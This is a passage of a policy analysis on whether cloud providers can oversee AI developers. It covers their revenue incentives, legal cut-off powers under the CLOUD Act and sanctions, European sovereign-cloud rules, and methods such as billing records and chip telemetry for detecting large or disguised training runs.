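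One internal document weakens the critics' case. In it, a provider noted that its risk was limited because it could rent the machines to others or use them itself if the developer ran out of money. It could do the same if it cut the developer off on a regulator's orders. It would then lose the developer's payments minus whatever the chips could earn elsewhere, and that difference might be small when chips are scarce. Microsoft and Amazon both said publicly in 2024 that they could not meet demand for AI computing. A regulator would probably meet more resistance in a slump, when no other customer was waiting for the machines.

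The FTC's evidence stops in September 2024, and the companies have since renegotiated some of the terms. Microsoft, for instance, gave up a right of first refusal in its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI, according to Parameter. FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they left open how a provider might exploit what the FTC called its "triple position" as investor, intermediary and competitor. They were looking for effects on competition, and their report describes how a provider could influence a developer but gives no example of a provider blocking a safety measure to protect its investment.

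Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, objected even to the staff's cautious predictions. Both voted to publish the findings, but in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Holyoak joined, Ferguson advised readers to skip the section on possible consequences or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He thought three partnerships were too few to support conclusions about an industry. That is a fair criticism of the predictions, but it does not apply to the contract terms.

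Other writers have overstated the FTC's findings. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator states that the FTC found providers favoring companies they had invested in over smaller start-ups when allocating scarce chips. In the FTC's published text, one provider complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its chips, and one wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups. Neither passage establishes that providers' investments determined who got the chips.

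Meyers and Bourreau (2025) view the partnerships more favourably. In *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, they found "limited evidence" that providers had unduly constrained developers' choices, and thought that providers' money had helped new developers enter the market. Amazon, Microsoft and the French and Belgian telecoms regulators supported the project, and the think tank that published the paper says it guarantees its authors' independence. Even if Meyers and Bourreau are right, a provider that does not constrain its partners may still be reluctant to report them.

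### Why neither of two providers would check first

Competition between providers is another problem, and would be one even if none of them owned shares in a developer. Suppose two providers, A and B, each earn 10 units from customers who would face a check, and checking costs a provider 1 unit. If only one provider checks, customers worth 4 units move to the other to avoid the check.

| | B checks | B does not check |
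|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | A earns 9, B earns 9 | A earns 5, B earns 14 |
| **A does not check** | A earns 14, B earns 5 | A earns 10, B earns 10 |

If B does not check, A earns 10 by not checking and 5 by checking. If B does check, A earns 14 by not checking and 9 by checking. A therefore earns more by not checking, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so neither checks voluntarily. A law that binds both providers removes the loss of 4 units, because customers can no longer avoid the questions by switching providers.

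Both providers would still earn 9 under such a law, 1 unit less than with no checks at all. With these payoffs, a provider might tolerate a mandate but would have no reason to ask for one unless the checks also brought it some benefit. They might prevent a disaster that would lead to lawsuits or a much harsher law. Suppose this protection is worth 2 units to each provider, but only if both check, since a dangerous customer turned away by one could otherwise go to the other. Each would then earn 11 under the mandate and 10 without it. Yet A could earn 14 by skipping the checks while B carried them out, so a voluntary agreement would not last.

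With these numbers, a provider will want a law requiring checks but refuse to check voluntarily if the shared benefit is worth between 1 and 5 units. Below 1, the checks are not worth their cost. Above 5, each provider would check without a law if it trusted the other to do the same. Microsoft's call for compulsory customer checks could therefore be sincere even if the company would not impose equally strict checks voluntarily.

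The mandate also needs enforcement. With a shared benefit of 2, a provider gains 3 units by cheating while its rival complies. If inspectors catch one violation in four, the fine must exceed 12 units to deter cheating, which is more than the provider earns from these customers in total. Better inspection would allow a smaller fine.

In practice, the 4 units will vary by customer. A developer committed to minimum payments until 2033 will not leave because a provider asks for its directors' names, but it might place its next contract elsewhere. Similarly, a provider that delays releasing its own model to run safety tests could lose users to a company that releases early.

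A rule that binds every cloud provider stops customers from fleeing to a more lenient one, but it still hurts a provider that depends on one customer. If the government ordered all providers to stop serving OpenAI, no rival cloud would gain the business, but Microsoft would still lose a customer worth $10 billion a quarter and much of the value of its stake in OpenAI. A rival with no shares in OpenAI and little revenue from it would lose far less.

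Smaller rivals have another reason for suspicion. Some compliance costs, such as a legal team or verification software, are about the same for large and small companies. If checks cost 1 unit a year, they take 1 percent of revenue from a provider earning 100 units and 10 percent from one earning 10. If the smaller provider gives up, the larger one might gain its customers. A large provider could then profit from a mandate that made nobody safer, which economists call raising rivals' costs.

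The two motives for requesting a mandate look alike from the outside, but the details of a provider's proposal give some indication of which one it has. A provider that mainly wants safety should be willing to exempt small sellers of modest amounts of compute, share its checking tools and accept inspection of its own AI work. Microsoft has said that large providers should share their tools, which would reduce the burden on smaller ones. But in 2023 it also proposed licences for the data centres that train advanced models, which would be another obstacle for a company trying to build a competing data centre.

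### What providers have asked for and resisted

If revenue determines what providers support, they should back rules that restrict other companies, accept rules that bind all providers equally, and resist rules that limit their own sales. The public record is limited, but most of it fits this pattern, with one large exception.

The GAIN AI Act is a good example of a rule that restricts other companies. The bill would make chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft supported it, while Nvidia, the leading seller of such chips, opposed it. National security may have been part of Amazon's and Microsoft's reasoning, but they were also among Nvidia's largest customers, and the bill would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers. It would have cost them little in export sales, because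 they rented out their own AI chips through their clouds and, as the FTC noted in early 2025, did not sell them.

The providers responded differently to the AI Diffusion Rule, an export rule that threatened their own foreign sales. Google and Oracle both complained about it. Opposing this rule while supporting the other is equally consistent with concern for American leadership in AI and concern for cloud revenue.

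Google's plan for domestic regulation would require relatively little of Google. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the public positions of five AI developers, including Google and Microsoft but not Amazon. Google proposes a new body that industry would fund and government would supervise. A developer would certify to this body that a significantly more capable model was ready for release, and the government would have no general discretion to block the release. Established audit firms would inspect each company every year, but at first they would mainly check whether it had followed its own stated process, so a company with a weak process could pass.

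Microsoft is the exception. Its 2023 plan included a regulator to license advanced models before deployment and notice to the government before large training runs. Its December 2026 proposals go further and would give public authorities the power to halt releases and restrict compute. Microsoft may believe that an AI disaster would cost it more than such rules would. Nobody can tell from the proposals how Microsoft would behave if a regulator used these powers against OpenAI.

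Pielemeier and colleagues mention that competitors, including Cohere, a smaller model developer, have also objected to the calls for regulation. A small company may object to a rule simply because it would have to obey it, so these objections do not prove that the large companies want to exclude anyone.

### Why a company with data centres might cooperate

Tan and Thelen reply to the critics that older internet companies such as Uber owned few physical assets, so they could move operations to places with lower taxes or looser rules. A cloud provider cannot take the land, buildings and power supplies it has bought abroad when a government passes a law it dislikes. Tan and Thelen think this helps explain why American technology executives became much friendlier to the government during Donald Trump's second term.

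Microsoft moved its AI research operations out of China and cut services to Chinese universities amid geopolitical tension, reversing decades of work to build a global company. This suggests that a provider will give up foreign customers to cooperate with its home government when that government cares enough, though the revenue Microsoft lost was probably small compared with what OpenAI pays it.

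Governments depend on the providers too. The United States has cloud contracts worth billions of dollars, some of them for the military, and it wants American companies to stay ahead of China. Tan and Thelen describe the result as an alliance in which the state helps companies build data centres at home and uses export controls against their competitors abroad. The Trump administration has also dropped conditions that its predecessor attached to support for data centres, such as complying with security measures.

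A provider's willingness to please the government does not guarantee oversight of AI, because if the government wants faster construction, a cooperative provider will build faster. Tan and Thelen's argument gives good reason to expect providers to obey a strict law that officials mean to enforce, but much less reason to expect them to accept oversight voluntarily when officials share their interest in growth.

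Fixed data centres also increase the pressure to keep customers, because a provider must pay most of their cost whether or not anyone rents the machines. The investment that makes a provider vulnerable to the state therefore also makes it rely on its largest tenants, and the outcome of a dispute may depend on whether the state or those tenants can hurt it more.

### Which kinds of oversight would cost most

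The five models of oversight would put very different amounts of revenue at risk. The ranking below runs from most to least costly for a hyperscaler. No regulator has used all five, so the ranking is a judgement based on the contracts and accounts described above.

| Rank | Governance model | Revenue at risk | What could reduce the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public power to halt training or release | Largest customers, shares in them and the provider's own models | Other customers may rent the idle chips |
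| 2 | Duties to let customers switch | Revenue that lock-in protects | Rivals' customers can leave too |
| 3 | Independent audit and inspection | Customers whom the provider would have let through a weak check | Inspectors can keep business secrets confidential |
| 4 | Customer checks and reporting | Customers who fail the check or refuse to answer | Every provider asks the same questions |
| 5 | Protection from foreign control | Savings from running one uniform network | Foreign customers may pay more for the protection |

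The order of the first two depends on how often the government would use its power to halt. One order against a customer such as OpenAI could cut Microsoft's revenue by a tenth, but a government might issue such an order once in ten years or never. Switching duties would affect far more customers every year. Besides making data easier to transfer, Ramzanali would ban egress fees, the bundling of unrelated products and discounts for committing to a minimum spend. A provider might reasonably fear those rules more than an emergency power it expected the government never to use.

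Providers have more reason to resist audits than customer checks, because audits make the checks harder to evade. A provider that reviews its own checks can ask every required question and still approve an important customer whose answers are poor. An independent inspector who reads the file could force the provider to turn that customer away. A provider might therefore welcome customer checks but resist independent inspection of them.

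Protection from foreign control comes last because it can bring in business. European governments worry that the US government could cut off their access to American clouds, and a provider that sells them a separate service may keep customers it would otherwise lose. The ranking would change completely if those governments bought only from European companies.

Ramzanali's preferred remedy goes beyond all five. Congress would make Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell their cloud businesses, much as earlier laws stopped railroads from owning coal mines. The new cloud companies could not own AI models or the applications built on them, so they would have no competing products to protect. Some investors think the separate companies would be worth more than the present conglomerates. If so, shareholders might not lose money. But an independent AWS would still depend on rent from AI developers, and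 it would lose one of its largest customers if it had to turn Anthropic away.

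## The case against giving cloud providers power over their customers

Some critics fear that cloud providers will protect dangerous customers for the revenue, while others fear that providers will obey government orders too readily. A provider that can disconnect a developer of dangerous AI can also disconnect a newspaper, a court or an oil refinery, and a government with authority over the provider can order it to. Privacy advocates hold this second view, as do industry groups such as the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, and European governments that want to depend less on American companies.

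### A switch that works on anyone

A provider cuts off a customer by closing an account or stopping some machines. The action is the same whether the customer is training an unlicensed model or has displeased a government minister, so only the law and the provider's policies protect the second customer, and both can change. A government that makes providers stop unsafe training runs could later add other grounds for cutting customers off, and a customer who objected would need months to move its work elsewhere.

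The privacy argument is that customer checks produce files that tax authorities, intelligence agencies and hackers might all want. If the provider never makes the record, nobody can demand it. Defenders of neutrality point out that an electricity company does not ask what a factory makes before it connects the power. They think sellers of computing should not ask what their customers do either, and should leave wrongdoing to the police and the courts.

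These objections have less force against a scheme that covers only a few huge training runs, as Egan and Heim proposed, but such a scheme may not be enough. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI systems increasingly gain abilities after training, for instance when users run a model with more compute or connect it to other software. They list governance of cloud deployment among the possible responses. If they are right, monitoring only training will miss much of the danger, but monitoring the rest will involve far more customers, which gives the objections more force.

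The weak point in this case is that every cloud provider can already close a customer's account under its own terms of service, and governments can already order some closures. A new AI law would add information about customers and new grounds for ordering closures. Opponents have to show that these additions would do more harm than good, and they usually begin with the powers that the United States already has.

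### What the CLOUD Act allows

In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which the company stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not reach data abroad. In March 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule, Congress changed the law by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act.

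The Act applies to companies that provide electronic communications or remote computing services and fall under the jurisdiction of American courts, even when their customers are not American. That includes Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and can include a European provider that does enough business in the United States.

A company that receives a valid order must disclose the data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. This covers the contents of messages and files as well as records about the customer. To get the contents, investigators generally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause to believe that the data contains evidence of a crime.

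Suppose a hospital in Lyon stores its files in Paris with the French subsidiary of an American provider. An American prosecutor serves a warrant on the parent company. The parent can retrieve the files itself or tell its subsidiary to, so it probably controls them in the legal sense. The location of the disks makes no difference. A court can also forbid the provider from telling the hospital about the warrant, at least for a time.

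The Act gives the provider 14 days to challenge an order if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States and disclosure might break the law of a country that has a special agreement with the US government. Britain and Australia have such agreements. In other cases, the provider can still ask the court to weigh the conflict with foreign law, but it is less certain to win. European law restricts data transfers to foreign authorities, so a provider may have to break one country's law to obey another's.

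Two limits of the CLOUD Act matter for the argument about AI. The Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt their customers' data, so a provider without the key can hand over only encrypted files. It also does not let anyone order a provider to stop serving a customer. That power comes from sanctions law, which lets the president forbid American companies to provide services to a named person or organisation. A safeguard against forced disclosure may not prevent a cut-off, and a safeguard against cut-offs may not prevent disclosure. Three episodes in 2025 involved different combinations of the two powers.

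### A prosecutor, a refinery and a Senate hearing

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned two Microsoft France executives under oath. Public bodies had entrusted French citizens' data to Microsoft, and the rapporteur asked Anton Carniaux, the company's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass that data to American authorities without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux answered that he could not guarantee it, but that it had never happened.

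Carniaux said Microsoft examines each request, resists those without a sound legal basis and tries to have the authorities approach the customer directly. If a request is valid, the company must comply. His answer drew a lot of attention in France, although the law it described was already seven years old. It is good evidence that Microsoft could not promise to keep the data from American authorities, but it does not indicate that the company had handed any over.

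The second episode concerned the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Court staff told the AP that Microsoft had cancelled the account.

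Microsoft gave a narrower account, saying that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and that it never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself. The statement leaves unclear who made the final decision. But nobody disputes that an official of an international court in the Netherlands lost a work account after an American order that neither the court nor the Dutch government had agreed to. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source product.

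The third case involved European sanctions. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns 49 percent of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner. The EU imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft suspended its services to the refiner a few days later. Nayara said it had lost access without notice to its own data and to software it had paid for. It also said that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension and that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of the European rules. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services within days and said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU.

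Nayara's case complicates the European complaint, because an American company enforced an EU decision against a customer in Asia. European governments object when Washington uses American providers' power to cut off customers, but they can also benefit from that power. The case also bears on whether providers accommodate outside rules, because Microsoft suspended a paying customer over a public authority's decision, though it reversed the suspension once Nayara went to court. In its later dispute over Israeli military surveillance, Microsoft relied on its own terms of service instead. Nayara was a tiny account compared with OpenAI, so its treatment is weak evidence of how Microsoft would treat a customer that brings in a tenth of its revenue.

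None of the three episodes involved a rule about AI. They are evidence that providers obey governments and that an order can affect someone few people would call dangerous, but they do not establish that a narrow AI law would lead to more such cut-offs.

### What providers sell as sovereign cloud

European customers began asking for protection, and American providers offered them products. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to contest in court any order to suspend its European cloud operations, and to write that promise into its contracts with European governments. In June it announced a wider range of "sovereign" services. Amazon and Google offer sovereign services too. The term "sovereign" covers at least three quite different arrangements, which providers can combine.

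The simplest safeguard is local staff. Microsoft's Data Guardian service, for example, gives employees who live in Europe control over remote access to European systems and logs what engineers do. AWS runs its European Sovereign Cloud through German companies and staffs it with EU residents. This protects customers against engineers elsewhere looking at data without permission, and it gives European courts people within their jurisdiction. But the employees still work for a group with an American parent, and an order to the parent may oblige it to tell them to comply. A local manager could refuse on the ground that European law forbids compliance, but customers should not rely on that refusal holding in an emergency.

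Under the second arrangement, the customer holds its own encryption keys, on its own equipment or with a company it trusts. A provider that receives an American warrant for stored files can then hand over only unreadable data. The protection is weaker while the files are in use, because ordinary software must decrypt data to work on it, though confidential computing is meant to protect data during that time. Holding the keys also doesn't prevent a provider from cutting off service, so Khan would still have lost his account if the court had held the key to his messages.

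The third arrangement puts an independent local company in charge. In France, Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which sells Microsoft's cloud services from its own data centres, and the defence company Thales controls S3NS, which does the same with Google's technology. In Germany, a subsidiary of SAP runs Delos Cloud on Microsoft software. If the American supplier cannot enter the system, it does not control the data and cannot close a customer's account, and American authorities could obtain little from it with a warrant.

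But the local company still needs the supplier's software. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to keep systems running and make decisions about them. Bleu may have legal sovereignty without full operational sovereignty. If the US government barred Microsoft from supplying Bleu, the service would keep running at first but would no longer receive security updates. *Cloudbusting* (Brackett, 2025) cites a Google report that attackers took an average of five days to exploit a newly disclosed vulnerability, down from 32 a year earlier. A local operator without updates could therefore be exposed to attacks within a week. Microsoft has offered to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners, but if they had to rely on those copies, they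 would have to maintain an enormous body of software that they did not write.

| Arrangement | Against a foreign demand for data | Against a foreign order to cut off service | What the American provider can still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local staff | Weak, because the parent still controls the company | Weak, for the same reason | Almost everything it could check before |
| Customer-held keys | Strong for stored data, weaker for data in use | None | Identity, payments and compute used, but not stored content |
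| Independent local operator | Strong if the supplier has no access | Strong at first, then weaker as updates stop | Very little, because the operator deals with the customer |

Brackett doubts that governments should start with rules about location. Such rules can distract from whether a system is secure against attackers, and central control of hardware and software is part of what makes large clouds cheap and reliable. This is a fair point about security in general, but it does not help a customer worried about an order from the provider's own government.

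### Europe's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU wants to turn these distinctions into purchasing rules. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, proposed on 3 June 2026, notes that three non-EU hyperscalers control over 70 percent of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission is concerned about foreign laws that mandate access to data and foreign decisions that could disrupt service.

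The European Commission's proposed act would require public bodies to buy cloud services that meet one of four assurance levels. Its definition of cloud services includes remotely hosted AI systems, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). An office that runs a tourism campaign could use level 1, for which providers assess themselves. Hospitals, energy agencies, courts and police forces whose work contributes to public order would need level 2, 3 or 4, depending on how sensitive the work is. An independent auditor would have to examine providers for those three levels.

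Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) sets out what the levels require. Level 1 requires infrastructure and customer data to stay in the EU. Level 2 also requires everyone who operates the service to be in the EU. At that level, a foreign-controlled provider must have measures to prevent foreign access to data and to avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls. Level 3 requires the provider to be under European ownership and control, unless the Commission has approved the country that controls it. Level 4 has no such exception and also requires control over the software.

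An American hyperscaler could aim for level 2, though it would probably have to rely on encryption or a local partner, since no contract exempts it from American law. Level 3 looks unattainable. To gain approval, a country must have no measures that could compel a provider to degrade or disrupt its service, or to enforce sanctions that European law does not recognise. It must also open its public contracts to European cloud companies. The United States would have to give up powers it used in 2025. The exception for sanctions that are legitimate under European law would leave the EU free to repeat what it did to Nayara.

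The proposal cannot become law until Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree on a text. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still classed it as legislation in progress on 18 November. That month, members of the Parliament said the Act should give Europe greater control over essential technologies and help its industry compete, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Once the Act was in force, governments would have a year to assess their risks, and public bodies would have up to another year to move. They could make exceptions if no recognised service was adequate or if the cost was disproportionate.

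The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, calls the proposal discriminatory and warns that it could fragment the market, according to Peters (2026) in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*. In *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, the law firm CMS calls ownership and jurisdiction imprecise tests of the risk but accepts that they matter for highly sensitive work.

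European providers have a different complaint. Their association, CISPE, says most independent European companies could not meet the conditions, so the Act would increase dependence on American technology (Lauwereys, 2026, *EU’s Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech*). The Commission responded that sovereignty does not depend on a provider's nationality, which is hard to reconcile with the ownership test at level 3. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, also expects the Act to preserve the status quo, because it treats dependence on foreign providers mainly as an information security problem. If CISPE and Irion are right, hyperscalers have less to fear from the Act than their trade association suggests, because many public bodies would stay at the lowest levels and the rest might buy American software through a local operator.

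### Protection that blinds the checkpoint

Society cannot rely on a cloud provider to monitor and stop customers if the provider is unable to see what they do or intervene. Every measure that protects a court in The Hague from the US government would also protect a developer of dangerous AI who bought the same service. A provider without the encryption keys cannot check stored files for misuse, and one that has handed operation to a local company may not know who the customers are.

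Identity checks and chip-hour counts still work when customers hold their own encryption keys, but monitoring finished models becomes much harder. A European ministry that wanted nobody outside Europe to read its prompts could accept Anthropic's human-review condition for Claude Fable 5 only if the reviewers were in Europe. A ministry that wanted no provider to read its prompts could not accept the condition at all.

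When an independent operator runs a cloud service abroad, oversight of its customers moves to the operator's country. If Bleu rented compute to a dangerous developer, a French authority could order it to stop, but Microsoft and the American government could not. Europeans want the arrangement for this reason, but it complicates an international system of checks, which would need the French authority to ask the same questions as its American counterpart and share the answers.

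American and European rules are already in tension. The American licensing rule of November 2026 is a trade control, and level 2 of the European proposal would require providers to avoid exposure to foreign trade controls. The overlap may be small in practice, because the European proposal concerns services for public bodies, which the American rule does not target. A provider could also run its public-sector service separately. But if the US government later used the same method to police dangerous training runs, a European government would have a principled reason to keep its data centres out of the system, even if it shared the concern about those runs.

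### Whether due process could contain the power

Supporters of the checkpoint reply that societies already give officials dangerous powers and limit those powers by law. Police need a warrant to search a house, for example, and the owner can challenge it. A law on compute could similarly set narrow triggers, require a decision by someone independent of the provider, and include a right of appeal.

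Narrow triggers would prevent most misuse of these orders. If the law allowed an order only for a training run above a very high threshold, or on evidence of a specific dangerous capability, no one could use it against a prosecutor's email account. The statute could also forbid officials to use customer files for other purposes and require providers to delete them after a fixed period. Thresholds can change over time, however, as Egan and Heim expected theirs to, and a legislature worried about open-weight models might drop them. An expiry date would at least make legislators vote on each extension.

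The customer also needs notice, the evidence against it and a chance to answer. The European proposal gives providers some of these protections. Authorities that investigate or fine them must respect their rights to be heard and to see the file, and affected parties can go to court. A law on compute would have to give the same rights to the customer, who would lose the service. Sometimes a hearing would come too late, for example if a model was spreading from one machine to another. The authority could then act first and justify its decision to a judge within a few days. A developer whose training run was stopped by mistake would lose time and money, but could resume from saved copies of its work.

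Appeals against the government will not help much if the provider cuts customers off before anyone orders it to, as Nayara says Microsoft did. A provider may do this because it would lose more by serving a forbidden customer than by disconnecting a lawful one. Suppose the first mistake would bring a fine of 100 units and the second would lose the provider 1 unit of revenue. The provider then does better to disconnect any customer it thinks is more than about 1 percent likely to be forbidden. If a lawful customer could also claim 24 units in compensation, that threshold would rise to 20 percent. If there were no compensation but the customer's business were worth 400 units, the threshold would be 80 percent.

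The same fine can therefore make a provider too harsh with small customers and too lenient with large ones, so critics who fear that providers will be too obedient and those who fear they will be too greedy may both be right about the same company. Compensation would help small customers, as would a rule that protects a provider from liability only when it follows a written order. Preventing leniency toward large customers would take a bigger fine or a regulator that makes the decision itself.

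This reply is weakest for foreign customers. Khan lost his account after a president used sanctions powers that predate the cloud, not because a law on AI lacked an appeals process. A new statute, however carefully drafted, would leave those powers as they are, and so would rejecting it. A European government could reasonably support strict checks on AI developers and still refuse to let an American company carry them out.

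## What a provider can learn about AI workloads without reading customer data

Whether cloud providers can oversee AI developers without reading customer data depends mostly on what the overseer wants to find. A provider can spot a very large training run from its own billing records, but it can rarely tell whether someone is using a finished model to do harm unless it looks at what they type. Supporters of this oversight say providers could do it with records they already keep, while privacy advocates suspect that providers would soon be reading customers' files.

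### What billing and operations already record

A provider has to know what a customer rented to bill for it, and it monitors its machines so it can repair them. Heim and colleagues studied providers' privacy policies and talked to cloud companies about the records that billing and monitoring produce. The table orders these records by how close they come to the customer's work.

| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show | Whether a customer could falsify it |
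|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details, such as name, payment card and IP address | Who opened the account | Who ultimately controls the customer | Yes, much of it |
| Billing data: type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Whether that was one large job or many small ones | Hardly at all |
| Cluster readings: power, traffic between machines | Which machines worked together, and how hard | What they were computing | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
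| Machine readings: how busy the chips and their memory are | Whether the activity resembles training | Which model or data the customer used | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and settings | Almost everything about the work | | Providers do not normally collect these |

The network layout helps a provider infer which machines are working on the same job, because two machines that cannot communicate are unlikely to be sharing one. Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, which can indicate whether machines elsewhere are taking part.

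Interviews with six commercial providers suggested that companies often already collect the cluster and machine readings to improve their services, so an oversight law would mostly give existing records a new use. Using these records is much less intrusive than opening customers' files, but customers agreed to their collection for billing and maintenance, not oversight. Heim and colleagues want the terms of service to explain how providers would collect, store and use the readings. They also warn that some machine readings could expose details of a customer's data.

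### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

The Biden administration's 2023 order, since revoked, required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a customer plans a run of that size on chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and pays $2 per chip-hour.

- 10²⁶ operations ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69.4 million chip-hours
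- 69.4 million chip-hours ÷ 20,000 chips ≈ 3,470 hours, or about 145 days
- 69.4 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $139 million

This customer would pay almost $1 million a day for nearly five months and would have to reserve 20,000 chips on one fast network in advance. No provider could overlook such an order, and the provider's sales staff would probably know about it before its engineers did.

A provider can also use this arithmetic to tell, from the bill alone, that a customer is not covered by a rule that starts at 10²⁶ operations. A customer that rented 500 chips for the same 145 days could have performed at most about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, even if every chip ran constantly at a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

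Billing records give a less precise measure of how much computing a large customer did. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, or about 130 million chip-hours, nearly twice the figure above. Estimates vary this much because they depend on how much useful work each chip does. Counters inside the chips can narrow the range. Even a perfect count would not show whether the customer trained one large model, trained ten smaller ones or answered users' questions.

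If the customer divided the run equally among five providers, each would see about 14 million chip-hours, a $28 million bill and 2 × 10²⁵ operations, below the 10²⁶ threshold. To detect the full run, someone would have to add up the five parts, which would be possible only if each provider reported jobs well below the threshold and identity checks linked the accounts to one owner.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes such a central record, which could use customer codes instead of names. Seferis and Fist expect fewer than ten cloud companies to be capable of frontier training, so the record would have few contributors. They assume a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, because a model that took three years would be out of date. To finish the example run in that time, a developer would need about 5,300 chips in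 constant use across all its providers. A regulator that tracked the rate of use as well as the total could therefore notice the run before it was complete.

Seferis and Fist base their conclusion on scenarios that assume providers report what they know. That reporting is only partly in place, and they consider the remaining obstacles mainly political. CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, describes what American providers know about their largest customers as "informal awareness", which is no substitute for a reporting system. Nobody has built the central record, although it would not be technically difficult.

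### Telling training from other work

Billing data doesn't show what the chips were doing. Several technical methods could narrow this down, and they differ in whom an overseer would have to trust. The readiness ratings in the table come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, where "near-term" means a method needs engineering but no fundamental research.

| Method | What it measures | Who supplies the evidence | Whom the overseer must trust | Readiness in April 2026 |
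|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Types, numbers and hours of chips | The provider | The provider | Usable now |
| Workload classification | Patterns of activity in chips and networks | The provider | The provider | Usable now with cooperative customers; near-term against evasion |
| Power monitoring | Electricity use | The provider, or the overseer's own meter | Whoever controls the meter | Usable now for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI |
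| Attestation | Which software a chip is running | The chip, which signs with a key from its manufacturer | The manufacturer | Needs research before regulators could rely on it |

Workload classification means sorting jobs into types, such as training a model, running one or simulating the weather. It works because training repeats a recognisable pattern. In each step, the chips run the model on some data, work backwards to calculate how its parameters should change, and then update them. Running a finished model involves only the first of these operations. A frontier training run also keeps tens of thousands of chips almost constantly busy and exchanges little data with the internet.

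Heim and colleagues describe how a provider might identify AI workloads without reading customer data. It would record known jobs on its own machines and train a classifier to tell them apart. Customers renting enough hardware for frontier training would declare their workloads, and the provider would compare these declarations with the classifier's results. It would investigate if they disagreed or the classifier was unsure.

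In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a classifier could distinguish AI training from other jobs using nine readings that Nvidia chips already supply, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It identified 98.9 percent of the training runs and wrongly flagged about 3.1 percent of the other jobs.

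Even with those error rates, a provider that applied the classifier to every customer would get many false alarms. Among 10,000 jobs that included 100 training runs, it would catch about 99 of the runs but also flag about 300 other jobs, so three in four alarms would be false. If the provider first used billing records to select the 100 largest jobs, and half of those were training runs, the classifier would catch 49 or 50 of them and wrongly flag one or two others. Classification is therefore much more useful after billing records have excluded most customers, and this order also protects the most privacy.

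Disguised training is harder to catch. The classifier averaged 92.2 percent accuracy on disguises it had not encountered before, but only 43 to 87 percent on the most difficult ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that classification becomes less accurate when developers distribute training across several providers. Rahman and Tajdari also used at most eight chips at a time. They did not test a run on 20,000 chips, which might be easier to recognise because it is so large and regular.

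### Measurements that do not depend on the provider

A cloud customer cannot easily alter the chips' readings, because the provider controls the software that runs beneath the customer's. A hyperscaler that trains its own model controls all the software and could report false readings to a regulator, so the regulator would need evidence from outside the machine.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) describe clamping a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five seconds of measurements, their classifier distinguished between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not seen. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent. After they prepared the detector for evasion, it caught at least 99 percent of three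 kinds of disguised training and 48 to 88 percent of the fourth. An additional rule raised the detection rate for the fourth kind to at least 98 percent.

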